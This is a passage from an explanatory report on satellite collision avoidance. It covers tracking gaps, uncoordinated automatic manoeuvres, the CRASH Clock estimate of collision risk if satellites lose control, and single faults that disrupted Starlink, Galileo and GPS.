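Five of the 12 tracking failures involved one object, RBSP A, which has long booms and an elongated orbit. SpaceX also complains that some operators publish physically impossible paths, such as a suborbital path for a satellite in a stable circular orbit. It says others understate their uncertainties.

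Newly launched satellites are a problem because collision checks for a launch end before the military has catalogued the objects the rocket released. SpaceX says this gap lasts between one day and several weeks. On 10 December 2025 the Chinese company CAS Space launched nine satellites, and two days later one of them passed close to Starlink-6079. Michael Nicolls of SpaceX said the distance was about 200 metres and that nobody had coordinated the deployment with existing satellites (Ma, *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*).

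CAS Space replied that launch checks do not normally extend to two days after launch. Jonathan McDowell accepts this in Jonathan's Space Report (2025), but adds that US tracking data came too late for SpaceX to move its satellite. The Space Force had catalogued this launch faster than usual, so better tracking alone would probably not provide data in time. Operators of newly launched satellites would also have to publish ephemerides as soon as possible after launch.

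An unannounced manoeuvre can invalidate an accurate prediction. In late 2025 a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another operator's satellite. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite changed its orbit, which cut the predicted distance to about 60 metres. Its operator was not sharing ephemerides. SpaceX detected the change with Stargaze, which uses the star trackers on SpaceX's own satellites to observe passing objects. Within an hour, the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance manoeuvre.

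Other operators have made the same complaint about Starlink. In October 2021 China moved its space station because Starlink-2305 was manoeuvring continuously and the Chinese controllers did not know its planned path. McDowell's analysis suggests the two would otherwise have passed within a kilometre of each other. The US government replied that the probability of a collision had not met its criteria for an emergency warning. China said its emails had gone unanswered, while the US government said it knew of no attempt at contact.

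An active satellite can usually avoid a dead one if tracking is good, because the dead one cannot make unannounced manoeuvres. If two dead satellites are on a collision course, neither can move out of the way. SpaceX's July 2026 filing lists four Starlink satellites that failed between March and June. One had re-entered the atmosphere by the end of June. SpaceX expected another, at 462 kilometres, to take about ten months to re-enter, and every other satellite on a crossing path has to avoid it until then.

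### When both satellites move

Two automatic systems can cancel out each other's manoeuvres. Suppose satellite A will pass 100 metres above satellite B, and both would normally climb to avoid a collision because air drag is slowly lowering their orbits anyway. A climbs 400 metres to pass 500 metres above B. At the same time, B climbs 600 metres to pass 500 metres above A's old path. They will now pass 100 metres apart again, with B on top, and both operators think the problem is solved. If A had climbed 500 metres, they would have been at exactly the same height.

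Each manoeuvre would have been safe if the other satellite had kept to its published path. NASA therefore insists that even fully automatic satellites announce their manoeuvres early enough for others to react. Another screening could also reveal the new danger, if there is still time to run it.

No collision of this kind seems to be on public record, but spacecraft have made uncoordinated manoeuvres at nearly the same time. On 1 July 2021 the Chinese station moved to avoid Starlink-1095. McDowell's analysis suggests that the satellite also made a small avoidance burn around then, apparently without any contact between the operators.

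In another case, the operators avoided the problem by switching the automatic system off. In spring 2021, a satellite newly launched by the internet company OneWeb was climbing past Starlink-1546. Early data put the miss distance at about 60 metres and the collision probability at 1.3 per cent. OneWeb decided to move its satellite and asked SpaceX to disable automatic avoidance on the Starlink satellite, which SpaceX did, according to a SpaceX filing reported by SpaceNews. The satellites passed more than a kilometre apart.

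The companies disagreed about what had happened. A OneWeb manager told the press that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision. SpaceX told the FCC that there had been no close call, that OneWeb had underestimated the uncertainty in its own data, and that the risk had become insignificant before OneWeb moved. OneWeb stood by its account. Either way, they needed emails and at least two phone calls to deal with one conjunction, which would be hard to repeat hundreds of times a day.

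### A mistake in the decision rule

Faulty software can also stop a satellite from reacting to good data. In September 2019, a Starlink satellite was due to pass close to Aeolus, an ESA research satellite. SpaceX at first decided not to move its satellite because the collision risk was only 1 in 50,000. The Space Review reports that the risk later rose to 1 in 1,000, but a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept the operator on duty from seeing the messages about it. ESA moved Aeolus instead.

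A bad software update could have a similar effect on thousands of satellites at once. If the software read uncertainties given in metres as kilometres, both uncertainties in the example would become a thousand times too large, and the calculated risk would fall from 1 in 600 to 1 in 200 million. Every conjunction would look harmless, so the satellites would stop making avoidance manoeuvres and no alarm would sound.

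Counting manoeuvres could reveal this mistake quickly. If Starlink's 975 manoeuvres a day are spread evenly, it should make almost seven every ten minutes, and the chance of it making none in that time is about one in a thousand. A rule that ignored only one type of conjunction would be much harder to notice. Operators can limit the damage by sending an update to a few satellites first and running the old rule alongside the new one to compare their decisions. As with a neural network, a trial without failures on those few satellites is only weak evidence that rare failures won't occur. If a fault stopped all avoidance, the time an operator would have to repair it would depend on the traffic. A measure called the CRASH Clock is meant to estimate that time.

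A faulty update can also make the fleet maneuver far too often. That would waste fuel and make published ephemerides out of date, so other operators would have to react to unnecessary maneuvers.

### Should a person approve each manoeuvre?

In the avoidance manoeuvre of late 2025, fast detection and screening were more important than acting without human approval. SpaceX argues that the manoeuvre might have failed if it had needed that approval, but the satellite had five hours, and an analyst on duty could have approved a prepared burn within minutes. Waiting for routine screening, which runs every eight hours, could have taken all five hours.

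The number of manoeuvres is a better argument for automation. Starlink makes 975 a day, or one about every 89 seconds. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 160 hours a day, or about 20 analysts on eight-hour shifts. SpaceX could probably afford this, but each analyst would have to approve nearly 50 similar burns per shift, almost all of them unnecessary in hindsight, and after months of this would be likely to stop checking properly. The workload would also grow faster than the fleet, since doubling the number of satellites in an orbital shell roughly quadruples the pairs that could meet, as Sgobba points out.

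The Aeolus case shows that waiting for a person can itself cause a failure. If nobody sees the message, nobody moves the satellite.

DLR's reasons for keeping analysts are that a wrong decision could destroy a satellite and that needless manoeuvres use up fuel and interrupt the mission. An operator with a few expensive satellites has few serious conjunctions and can study each one. For Starlink, an unnecessary burn does little harm compared with a collision, so it can use a simple rule that moves satellites more often than necessary. NASA notes that a stricter threshold may allow simpler risk assessment.

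A sensible division would leave routine cases to the rule and pass unusual ones to people. The unusual cases would include conjunctions with a crewed station, a satellite that may also move, or an object whose tracking data are too poor for the rule. SpaceX already coordinates with other operators hundreds of times in half a year, or at most a few times a day. The satellite still needs a safe default in case nobody answers, which should usually be to move unless the other operator has already agreed to. People can't make up for missing data, however, and most of SpaceX's 22 failures happened because usable predictions weren't available in time.

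### Right of way, shared plans and common screening

Ships and aircraft have rules about who gives way, but no global regulation set such rules for satellites in 2021. *Starlink and OneWeb have their first avoidance maneuver with each other's constellations* (2021) quotes a Space Force official who described direct contact between OneWeb and SpaceX as "the art of the possible". In practice, Starlink usually moves, and SpaceX says that, apart from special agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months to May 2026.

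A policy of always giving way works while only one large fleet follows it. If a second fleet adopted the same policy, both satellites might move and cancel out each other's manoeuvres. If each operator expected the other to give way, neither satellite would move. SpaceX uses a different arrangement for satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits on their way up or down. The passing satellite is responsible for avoiding a collision well before the encounter, and Starlink takes over shortly before it. Starlink can still act if the first manoeuvre fails or is too small, and the two manoeuvres are less likely to cancel out because they happen at different times. But the arrangement depends on Starlink receiving the other satellite's new path in time.

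Operators therefore need to share their plans quickly. NASA recommends that satellites in low Earth orbit publish seven days of predicted positions, including planned manoeuvres, at least once a day, and three times a day below 500 kilometres. It also wants new predictions screened against those of other active satellites almost immediately. It rejects the objection that such data reveal trade secrets, on the grounds that the safety benefit is greater.

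New screening services could make this easier. SpaceX tested its platform with more than a dozen operators and opened the free Stargaze service to outside operators on 25 August 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). Screening takes minutes instead of hours. Operators must submit their own ephemerides to receive warnings, which gives them a reason to share.

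The US government is building a public service called TraCSS. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*, SpaceX became the service's tenth test user in 2025, and the government at the time planned a full release for January 2026. NASA's handbook still described TraCSS as under development in August 2026.

A shared service can become a weak point. The three failures during Space-Track outages happened when warnings had only one route to a satellite. If many operators relied on Stargaze alone, a fault could leave all their satellites without warnings, and a competitor would control their safety data. NASA recommends that operators keep using the military screening service even if they buy or receive another one. This gives them a second source of warnings, unless both services depend on the same bad ephemeris.

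Trials of these services should include conjunctions between two automatic systems, with late messages and incorrect uncertainty estimates. A test in which every operator sends good data on time would omit the conditions behind most known failures.

Lewis proposes to avoid the problem by keeping large constellations at separate altitudes, so that their satellites never cross. That would remove many conjunctions without any new software. But the first company to fill an altitude could then keep everyone else out. China's Thousand Sails constellation is also expected to use regions similar to Starlink's.

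## What happens when many satellites can no longer steer

Collision avoidance works only if at least one of the two objects can manoeuvre. A software fault, a cyberattack or a violent solar storm could leave thousands of satellites unable to do so at once. Sarah Thiele, Aaron Boley, Samantha Lawler and their colleagues have calculated how soon satellites might then start to collide. Their measure, the CRASH Clock, is the expected time until a potential collision between tracked objects in low Earth orbit if all manoeuvres stopped (Outer Space Institute, *CRASH Clock*, 2026). In May 2026 it stood at 2.5 days.

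### Deriving the clock

In this model, satellites move in random directions within a thin spherical shell around the Earth. n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, V is the volume of the shell, and v is the typical speed at which two satellites meet. A is the area around a satellite that another must pass through to count as a potential collision.

In one second, a satellite sweeps out a volume of A·v, which contains n·A·v other satellites on average. The shell holds n·V satellites, so multiplying the two gives the encounters of the whole shell. This counts each encounter twice, once for each satellite involved, so the result must be halved:

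rate = ½·n²·A·v·V.

For the crowded shell near 550 kilometres, the researchers use a satellite density of n = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per cubic kilometre, a collision cross-section of A = 300 square metres, a relative speed of v = 10 kilometres per second and a shell thickness of 30 kilometres. The shell then has a volume of about 18 billion cubic kilometres and holds some 3,600 satellites. Each satellite would have a potential collision once every 53 years on average. For the whole shell, the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per second, or one every 11 days.

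The clock is 1 divided by the sum of the rates for all the shells, including encounters with debris and old rocket stages. In June 2025 it was 5.5 days, so this one shell accounted for about half of the total rate.

The number of satellites enters the formula squared. Twice as many satellites in the same shell therefore produce four times as many potential collisions.

### From 164 days to 2.5

The clock becomes more useful for engineers when they turn it into a time limit for recovery. If T is the clock's value and t the time without manoeuvres, the chance of at least one potential collision is

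P = 1 − exp(−t/T).

The table applies this to values from the Outer Space Institute and, for May 2026, from an article by the researchers that Stuff (2026) republished.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance within 24 hours | Time until the chance reaches 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6 per cent | 40 hours |
| January 2021 | 62 days | 1.6 per cent | 15 hours |
| January 2023 | 11 days | 9 per cent | 2.7 hours |
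| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17 per cent | 80 minutes |
| January 2026 | 3.8 days | 23 per cent | 55 minutes |
| March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28 per cent | 43 minutes |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33 per cent | 36 minutes |

In 2018 a team could have spent a day and a half finding and repairing a fault before the risk reached 1 per cent. By May 2026 it had 36 minutes, less than half the time a satellite takes to circle the Earth. An operator with a single ground station might not be in contact with its satellites in that time. Accepting a 10 per cent risk would extend the limit to about six hours, enough for people to do some useful work but not for a long investigation.

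The clock has recently fallen faster than the growth in satellite numbers would suggest. Between June 2025 and May 2026, the rate of potential collisions rose by a factor of 2.2. The number of active satellites grew by 29 per cent in the year to September 2026, which would raise the rate by a factor of only about 1.7 if their distribution had stayed the same. The satellites have probably also become more concentrated, as NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) lists dozens of Starlink batches all orbiting between about 460 and 485 kilometres.

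Two other figures, 2.8 days now and 121 days in 2018, still circulate, for example in FOD News' *TIME Investigation*. They come from the first version of the researchers' preprint, a paper released before peer review, which the team revised after feedback from colleagues. FOD News' *New Peer-Reviewed Study Puts CRASH Clock LEO Collision Risk at 2.5 Days* (2026) mixes the two versions by treating 2.8 days as the value for April 2026. This makes the decline look slight, although the value in the revised series more than halved in under a year.

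### How literally to take 36 minutes

The clock counts close approaches, many of which would end in a miss. An area of 300 square metres corresponds to two satellites passing within about ten metres of each other. Whether they touch depends on their size and how their solar panels are turned. Using distances about half as large, the researchers get 23 days for June 2025 instead of 5.5. If the same ratio held in May 2026, the clock would have stood at about ten days, and the risk would have reached 1 per cent after two and a half hours.

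The formula also assumes that the risk is the same in the first minute as on the third day. But satellites will already have moved to avoid the most dangerous approaches predicted for the next few hours, so the early risk is probably lower. How much lower depends on how far ahead each operator acts, and no published calculation seems to include this effect.

Satellites in a constellation do not move at random either, because their operators space them to miss each other. To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated the actual orbits from the catalogue, and the number of close approaches agreed with the formula to within a factor of two. In one run, a piece of debris passed less than 30 metres from a satellite within the first three hours. The average is a poor predictor for any single emergency, because the first collision could come within hours or after several weeks.

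Most of the satellites belong to one company's network, Starlink, so it matters less that all operators are unlikely to lose control on the same day. By the researchers' figures for June 2025, about nine-tenths of the potential collisions would have involved at least one Starlink satellite. If only Starlink failed, other operators could still steer around its satellites, but those satellites could hit each other.

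The clock excludes debris too small to track. NASA estimates that there are about 100 million millimetre-sized pieces, compared with about 50,000 trackable objects. Even working satellites cannot dodge the small pieces, so a loss of steering would not make such impacts much more frequent.

### What one collision does

At ten kilometres per second, a fragment the size of a hockey puck has as much energy as two kilograms of TNT. When it shatters a satellite, the pieces leave at slightly different speeds and soon spread into a ring around the Earth. According to an article by researchers in Stuff, tracking networks typically need about 100 days to catalogue half of the debris from a collision. Until then, even fully working satellites cannot avoid many of the new fragments.

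If these fragments hit other satellites and produce new fragments faster than air drag removes them, the debris grows without further launches, a runaway process known as Kessler syndrome. In The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers believe a satellite crash could happen in 5.5 days*, Boley says this can take decades to build, and Thiele points out that the Crash Clock covers only the first collision. News reports nonetheless often present Kessler syndrome as an immediate consequence of lost control. TechSpot's *The "Crash Clock" shows how close we are*, for instance, opens by warning that a single misstep could start a chain reaction, although it later quotes Thiele's denial that Kessler syndrome is days away.

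A rough calculation shows why it is so slow. Suppose a collision leaves 1,000 sizeable fragments in the shell from the worked example, and each satellite's body presents a target of 20 square metres. Each fragment would then hit a satellite about once every 800 years, so all 1,000 together would cause slightly more than one impact a year, even if no satellite moved aside. In practice, many fragments would end up at other altitudes, and operators could avoid the larger ones after cataloguing them. Smaller fragments are more numerous and would hit satellites more often, but they would usually disable a satellite without shattering it.

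Over the first weeks, the greater danger would be a continued loss of control. At the May 2026 rate, a month without manoeuvres would bring about 12 potential collisions, or about three using the smaller distances. Each would involve objects already in orbit and would not require debris from an earlier collision.

An analysis by Hugh Lewis and Donald Kessler found that the dense shell near 550 kilometres is the only region below 800 kilometres already above the threshold for runaway growth in debris. ESA (2025) expects total debris to keep growing even without new launches, because break-ups add fragments faster than they fall out of orbit.

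### Three break-ups at different heights

The last collision between two satellites happened in 2009, when the American communications satellite Iridium 33 hit the defunct Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 at an altitude of 770 kilometres. Low Earth orbit remained usable and now holds nearly 20 times as many satellites as it did then. But fragments at that height can stay up for decades, so operators are still dealing with the debris.

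Starlink 34343 broke up much lower, at about 560 kilometres, on 29 March 2026. SpaceX lost contact with the satellite, and the tracking company LeoLabs detected "tens" of objects near it. FOD News (2026) reports that the cause was apparently a release of energy inside the satellite rather than an impact. SpaceX saw no danger to the International Space Station. *Second Starlink satellite suffers anomaly, generating debris* reports that LeoLabs expected the fragments to come down within weeks. It also mentions a similar event on 17 December 2025. According to EarthSky's *Starlink satellite unexpectedly breaks up, scattering debris* (2026), some debris should come down within weeks, but large pieces should take a few years. The difference is plausible because drag slows light fragments much more than heavy ones.

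The satellites near Starlink 34343 could still manoeuvre when it broke up, so the event only showed how debris affects satellites under control. If the same fault had destroyed it while the nearby satellites were out of control, they could not have avoided even the fragments that radar could detect.

On 5 October 2026 the Soviet weather satellite Meteor 2-7, which had been dead for decades, broke up at around 855 kilometres. The debris specialist Jim Shell suspects that an untracked fragment hit it, but thinks nobody will ever know (Whitt, 2026, *Another satellite breakup raises concerns about space junk*). Other satellites that stay in orbit after their operators permanently lose control of them can also break up.

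### When a whole fleet enters safe mode

A single satellite in safe mode may stop avoiding collisions. NASA calls a disabled spacecraft a "sitting duck", but working satellites nearby can steer around it.

This protection weakens quickly as more satellites fail together. If a fraction f of the satellites can't manoeuvre, the share of pairs in which neither can move is f². Suppose the clock is 2.5 days when every satellite has failed. If a random tenth of them fail, the expected time until a potential collision between two disabled satellites is 250 days. If half fail, it is ten days, and if nine-tenths fail, about three. The estimate leaves out debris and assumes that every working satellite avoids every disabled one, so the real times would be shorter.

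The same relationship makes partial recovery valuable. After a complete failure, restoring control to half of the satellites would remove three-quarters of the pairs in which neither satellite can steer. An operator should therefore recover the satellites it can without waiting for a repair that works on all of them, starting with the densest shell, where each recovered satellite protects the most others.

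A mass switch to safe mode could also make the satellites harder to track. When a satellite in low orbit turns its panels towards the Sun, it presents a different area to the thin air, so its drag changes and its published path becomes wrong. Radar can easily follow one such satellite, but thousands would have to share the same sensors.

### What solar storms have tested

A strong solar storm heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites by different amounts. Such a storm is the closest we have come to a real test of losing control in low Earth orbit. During three days in May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites there manoeuvred, mostly to make up for the extra drag. TechSpot reports that some predicted positions shifted by kilometres within hours.

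Most of these satellites did what their operators wanted, but the combined effect was that nobody could reliably predict close approaches for a time. Each burn put the satellite's published path out of date, and changing drag quickly made new predictions inaccurate. A rule to act only when the calculated collision probability passes a threshold is little help under these conditions because of probability dilution, in which large uncertainty about the satellites' positions lowers the calculated probability and can hide a dangerous approach.

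No satellites collided during the 2024 storm, but they could still steer, so the storm tested only the loss of good predictions. The storms of 1859 were at least twice as intense, and each lasted from a day to several days. If a storm of that size also disabled the satellites, there would be a one in three chance of a potential collision within a day. It is unknown whether such a storm would disable thousands of satellites at once.

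Automatic avoidance can add to the disorder. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) finds from Starlink tracking data that avoiding a single outside object could set off up to 41 further manoeuvres within the constellation. A satellite that avoids debris may come too close to a neighbour, which then has to move as well. In one case, a fragment from a Russian anti-satellite test led to 27 such manoeuvres. The paper infers these sequences from observed orbits, since SpaceX does not publish the reason for each burn. They suggest that a fleet returning to service after a long failure should not start avoiding everything at once.

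### Engineering for a loss of control

The most direct remedy is a safe mode that can still avoid collisions. Each satellite would store the predicted paths of nearby objects for the next few days and keep enough equipment running to determine its own position and fire its thrusters. If this prevented 90 per cent of potential collisions, the expected time until a collision, as calculated for May 2026, would rise from 2.5 days to 25 days, and the time until a 1 per cent risk of one would rise from 36 minutes to six hours.

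A satellite in such a mode should move only for serious risks and then return to its published path, because its stored predictions become less reliable every hour and it can't tell others its plans if its radio link has failed. Two satellites in this mode also need a fixed rule for which one moves, such as the one with the lower catalogue number, because their manoeuvres may cancel out if both move. Like any safe mode, this one must not use the software whose failure activated it.

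Lower orbits also limit the damage, because air drag clears them within years. NASA notes that SpaceX has begun to lower many of its Starlink satellites. SatNews (2026) reports that in January 2026 the FCC allowed more Starlink satellites but put off a decision on 14,988 that SpaceX had proposed for orbits above 600 kilometres. Lowering the satellites does not lengthen the CRASH Clock, and packing them into a thinner shell shortens it. Dead satellites on their way down also pass through the altitudes of crewed stations. Still, a collision at 480 kilometres is much better than the same collision at 800, where the debris may stay in orbit for longer than a human lifetime.

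Drag also removes satellites whose operators can no longer command them. This passive decay needs no working thrusters, radio or software, so it is the only form of disposal that a fleet-wide fault cannot disable. Satellites that must operate in higher orbits depend on an active descent at the end of their lives. According to ESA's latest findings, summarised in *Space is getting crowded. Here’s the latest satellite report* (Whitt, 2026), more spacecraft now make controlled re-entries, but too many still stay in crowded orbits.

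Operators can lengthen the expected time before a collision by spacing satellites out. If they split a fleet equally between two separate shells, each as large as the original, each shell has a quarter of the original collision rate, and the two together have half. Ten such shells would cut the total rate to a tenth. This works only until the shells mix, which can happen because satellites without control slowly sink at different rates. Spacing also does not help spacecraft that have to cross the shells. Lawler points out that China's planned constellations, which would fly higher, must all pass through Starlink's shells.

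A better design would choose orbits on which satellites keep missing each other for a set time after losing control. This would apply the idea behind the safe elliptical paths that engineers use for docking to a whole fleet. If an operator needs two days to restore control, the orbits should remain safe for longer than two days with every thruster off. A simulation could test this before launch and, if it included realistic drag, would also show how soon the satellites would be at risk of colliding.

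### A million satellites for computing

These safety margins would have to be much larger for the planned orbital data centres. The FCC approved SpaceX's Starmind constellation of up to one million computing satellites on 25 November 2026. They may orbit at 500 to about 1,002 kilometres, according to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026). The first must be in service by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040.

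The approval requires SpaceX to submit a final debris plan before it places any of the satellites above 600 kilometres, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). Amazon's satellite company and other objectors had warned about collisions and failed disposal. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that SpaceX promised to release the satellites at lower altitudes and check that they work before raising them. This helps with satellites that arrive faulty but does not protect against a fault that appears in all of them years later.

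SpaceX may never launch all 1 million satellites. Operators sometimes request more satellites than they intend to launch, according to a Reuters report reproduced in HeadTopics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026). SpaceX once sought permission for 42,000 Starlink satellites and has about a quarter of that number in orbit.

If all 100,000 satellites of the first large milestone lost control while spread evenly over the permitted altitudes, the formula with A = 300 square metres gives a potential collision about every six hours. For one million satellites, it gives one about every four minutes. These figures are not forecasts, because SpaceX would certainly arrange the orbits better than at random. But they mean that a fleet of this size could not rely on regaining control in time, so its orbits would have to keep the satellites apart while nobody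 could steer them.

Recovery would also depend on reaching the satellites. Starmind is to use laser links, with radio only as a backup for commands. A satellite that has lost control of its attitude cannot point a laser accurately, so radio would become the main route. SpaceX would need to show how many satellites can use the radio backup at the same time. Mathur reports in *Data centres in space?* that the FCC is still reviewing other companies' proposals for orbital data centres, whose satellites would share the same region of space. A clock calculated for one fleet alone would therefore be too optimistic.

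## How one fault disables a whole satellite network

The collision calculations for an uncontrolled fleet assume that thousands of satellites can fail together. A constellation has plenty of spares, but they protect only against separate failures. A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables many units at once, including those meant to back each other up. No such failure is publicly known to have stopped a large fleet from steering, but single faults have disrupted the services of Starlink and two navigation systems, the European Galileo and the American GPS. All three faults arose on the ground, and none has been publicly linked to machine learning.

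### Why more backups help so little

Suppose a system has three units, any one of which can do the job, and each fails with probability p = 0.001. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is p³, or one in a billion. The beta-factor model, which comes from nuclear engineering, adds a number β, the share of a unit's failures that strike all the units together:

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

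With β = 0.05, the first term is 5 in 100,000 and the second is less than one in a billion. The probability of system failure is therefore about 50,000 times the figure from simple multiplication. Adding a fourth unit would barely reduce the risk because it wouldn't change the first term, but halving β would cut the risk almost exactly in half.

The same reasoning applies to a fleet of 10,000 satellites that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a disabling fault, again with β = 0.05. The operator would lose nine or ten satellites a year on average to separate faults, which customers would hardly notice, and would have a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of losing the whole fleet.

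Shared software can push β much higher, because every copy of a program or a trained neural network has the same flaws. But a shared flaw stops the whole fleet at once only if something triggers it in every satellite. A neural network that fails at one rare combination of attitude and wheel speed will disable satellites one by one, which gives the operator time to react. A particular date, a solar storm or a faulty upload can trigger a flaw in all of them within hours.

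Uploads deserve the most attention because they happen often. If an operator updates its fleet every two weeks and one update in 1,000 contains a fault that disables every satellite, it can expect such a failure about once in 38 years, or about once in four years if the rate is one update in 100. The fault rates here are illustrative. Nobody seems to have published a measured β for satellite software or for neural networks in orbit.

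### Starlink: a working fleet without a working network

On 24 July 2025, Starlink users around the world lost their connections for roughly two and a half hours, starting at about 19:13 UTC. Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025) reports that Michael Nicolls of SpaceX attributed the outage to a "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network", and not to the satellites or other hardware.

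Outside measurements support this. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet traffic, reports in *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) that every region failed at once. Faulty satellites would have caused trouble that moved from region to region, because a Starlink satellite circles the Earth in 91 to 95 minutes. Many terminals kept searching for a satellite. Others reached a ground station through one, but their traffic went no further. ThousandEyes concluded that the control plane, the central software that assigns terminals to satellites and routes their traffic, had failed. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured a fall in connectivity to 16 per cent of its normal level (Malik, *Starlink suffers rare global outage as software failure disrupts services worldwide*).

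Terminals depend on this central software continuously. They switch between satellites at 12, 27, 42 and 57 seconds past each minute. *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (2026) lists a separate error code for a terminal that has not received satellite positions from the central controller. Such a terminal can be offline even with a healthy satellite overhead.

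SpaceX told its resellers that the trouble began with an upgrade of its "ground-based compute clusters". According to PCMag, the company blamed a rare mix of factors that overloaded the system while distributing traffic among these computers. There is no public report that the satellites stopped avoiding collisions.

Starlink's *Progress 2025* explains that customers always have several satellites in view and several ground sites to route data through. This redundancy protected them in April 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost power and the satellites used laser links to reach ground stations elsewhere in Europe. It could not help in July, because the fault was in software that all those routes shared.

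Clark (2025) reports in *Starlink kept me connected to the Internet without fail* that the outage was the longest widespread one since Starlink opened to consumers nearly five years earlier. He describes it as an inconvenience for many users but the loss of a critical lifeline for some in health care and the military. ABI Research's *When the Sky Went Dark* adds that emergency response systems suffered delays and that Starshield, SpaceX's service for the US government, also went offline.

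In August 2025 another global outage left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report in MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). New Space Economy describes a further outage in September and attributes it to a solar storm, but that explanation is unconfirmed. Outage.Report's *Is Starlink down?* lists only one incident, lasting 17 minutes, for the twelve months to November 2026, but it relies on user reports and could easily miss others.

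### Galileo: two control centres and one fault

Galileo has control centres at Fucino in Italy and Oberpfaffenhofen in Germany. DLR (2019), which hosts the German centre, confirmed that a fault in July 2019 disrupted equipment at both. The European GNSS Service Centre traced the incident to a ground equipment malfunction that upset the calculation of time and orbit predictions. Satellites broadcast these predictions in their navigation message, and a receiver needs them to work out its position.

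De Selding reports in *Galileo July outage caused by ‘mishandling & improper installation of equipment’* that an independent inquiry found the malfunction occurred because staff had mishandled equipment installed temporarily during a ground segment upgrade, and because some equipment was badly installed. The public findings do not explain in detail how the fault came to affect both centres.

Recovery took days because engineers first had to work out how the faults depended on one another. The Service Centre later called the incident a six-day interruption of navigation and timing. *July Galileo Service Incident Inquiry Board Results* (2019), from Spaceopal, the company that leads Galileo's operations, gives the duration as one week from 10 July. Initial services returned on 18 July.

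Most users noticed little of the outage. AIN's *Europe's Galileo GNSS Malfunction Was 'Major Incident'* (2019) reports that receivers able to use several navigation systems switched to others, such as GPS. Receivers that relied on Galileo alone lost service, but the satellites' search-and-rescue function kept working. The other systems had their own satellites, software and staff, which made them a much better backup than a second control centre within Galileo.

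The outage may not have broken Galileo's service commitments. *The July Galileo Outage* calculates that those commitments allowed a full interruption of 6.9 days within any 30. A monthly average is a poor safety requirement because users can usually cope with many short gaps far better than with a single week-long one.

### GPS: a wrong number on half the fleet

The GPS error of January 2016 is the best documented of the three cases. GPS keeps its own continuous time. Many users need UTC, the world's civil time, which occasionally gains a leap second, so the satellites also broadcast the numbers for converting one into the other. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, give the formula, which simplifies to

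offset = leap seconds + A₀ + A₁ × (t − t_ref),

where t is the current time and t_ref a reference time that should lie about 70 hours ahead when a satellite first broadcasts the data.

In the flawed data, t_ref was 11 May 2014, A₀ was −13.70 microseconds and A₁ was 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds per second. 625 days later, the A₁ term had grown to 0.67 microseconds, so receivers that used the data were wrong by about 13.0 microseconds. The correct data gave a value of about 0.002 microseconds.

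The US Air Force said the fault was in ground software and appeared when it removed the oldest satellite, SVN 23, from the constellation. The RNT Foundation's *GPS Anomaly* (2016) reproduces its statement. The error then spread through the routine uploads of new data that operators normally send to each satellite once a day, one after another. The first satellite broadcast the flawed numbers at 23:26 on 25 January, five had done so within an hour, and 15 of the 30 had by 07:46 the next morning. Operators verified the problem at 07:49, after complaints from users, and stopped the uploads. The last satellite received correct data at 13:11.

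The satellites broadcast wrong data for nearly 14 hours. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* describes the problem as resolved within six hours, which is true only if counted from when the operators knew about it.

Positions were unaffected because receivers calculate them in GPS time. A 13-microsecond error in one satellite's clock data would have made the measured distance to that satellite wrong by almost four kilometres. A small but valuable group of timing users had serious trouble. Several telecoms clients of the timing company Chronos faced 12 hours of system errors, according to *GPS error caused '12 hours of problems' for companies* (2016), a repost of a news report.

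Receivers could have avoided the problem. The reference time was almost two years old, and many receivers rejected the data because each data set is valid for only about six days. Everyone on Earth could also receive at least one correct data set throughout. Kovach and colleagues show that a receiver choosing the data set with the latest reference time within the next 72 hours would have stayed within two billionths of a second of the correct time. They acknowledge that this rule would not catch a wrong value of A₀ with a plausible date. Comparing data from several satellites might catch it, unless they all broadcast the same mistake.

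### What fails on the ground

Losing a satellite signal affects some services much sooner than others, depending on how much timing error they tolerate and how good their own clocks are. Many mobile networks send and receive on one frequency in alternating time slots, so their base stations must stay within about 1.5 microseconds of a common time or they interfere. Grid operators compare the timing of the alternating current at distant points. At 60 cycles per second, a timing error of about 26 microseconds would use up the usual accuracy allowance for these measurements. European rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of UTC.

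An error of 13 microseconds would therefore have exceeded the limit for mobile networks, used half the allowance for the grid and stayed within the limit for traders. Such an error matters to a mobile network mainly if the clocks of neighbouring base stations differ, which was possible in 2016 because only half the satellites had the error.

When the signal disappears, a local clock can take over. Its time error grows by its frequency error multiplied by the elapsed time. The table assumes a constant frequency error, so real clocks may reach the limits sooner.

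| Backup clock and assumed frequency error | Mobile network (1.5 µs) | Power grid (26 µs) | Trading (100 µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good quartz oscillator, 1 in 10 billion | 4 hours | 3 days | 12 days |
| Rubidium clock, 1 in 100 billion | 42 hours | 30 days | 4 months |
| Caesium clock, 1 in a trillion | 17 days | 10 months | 3 years |

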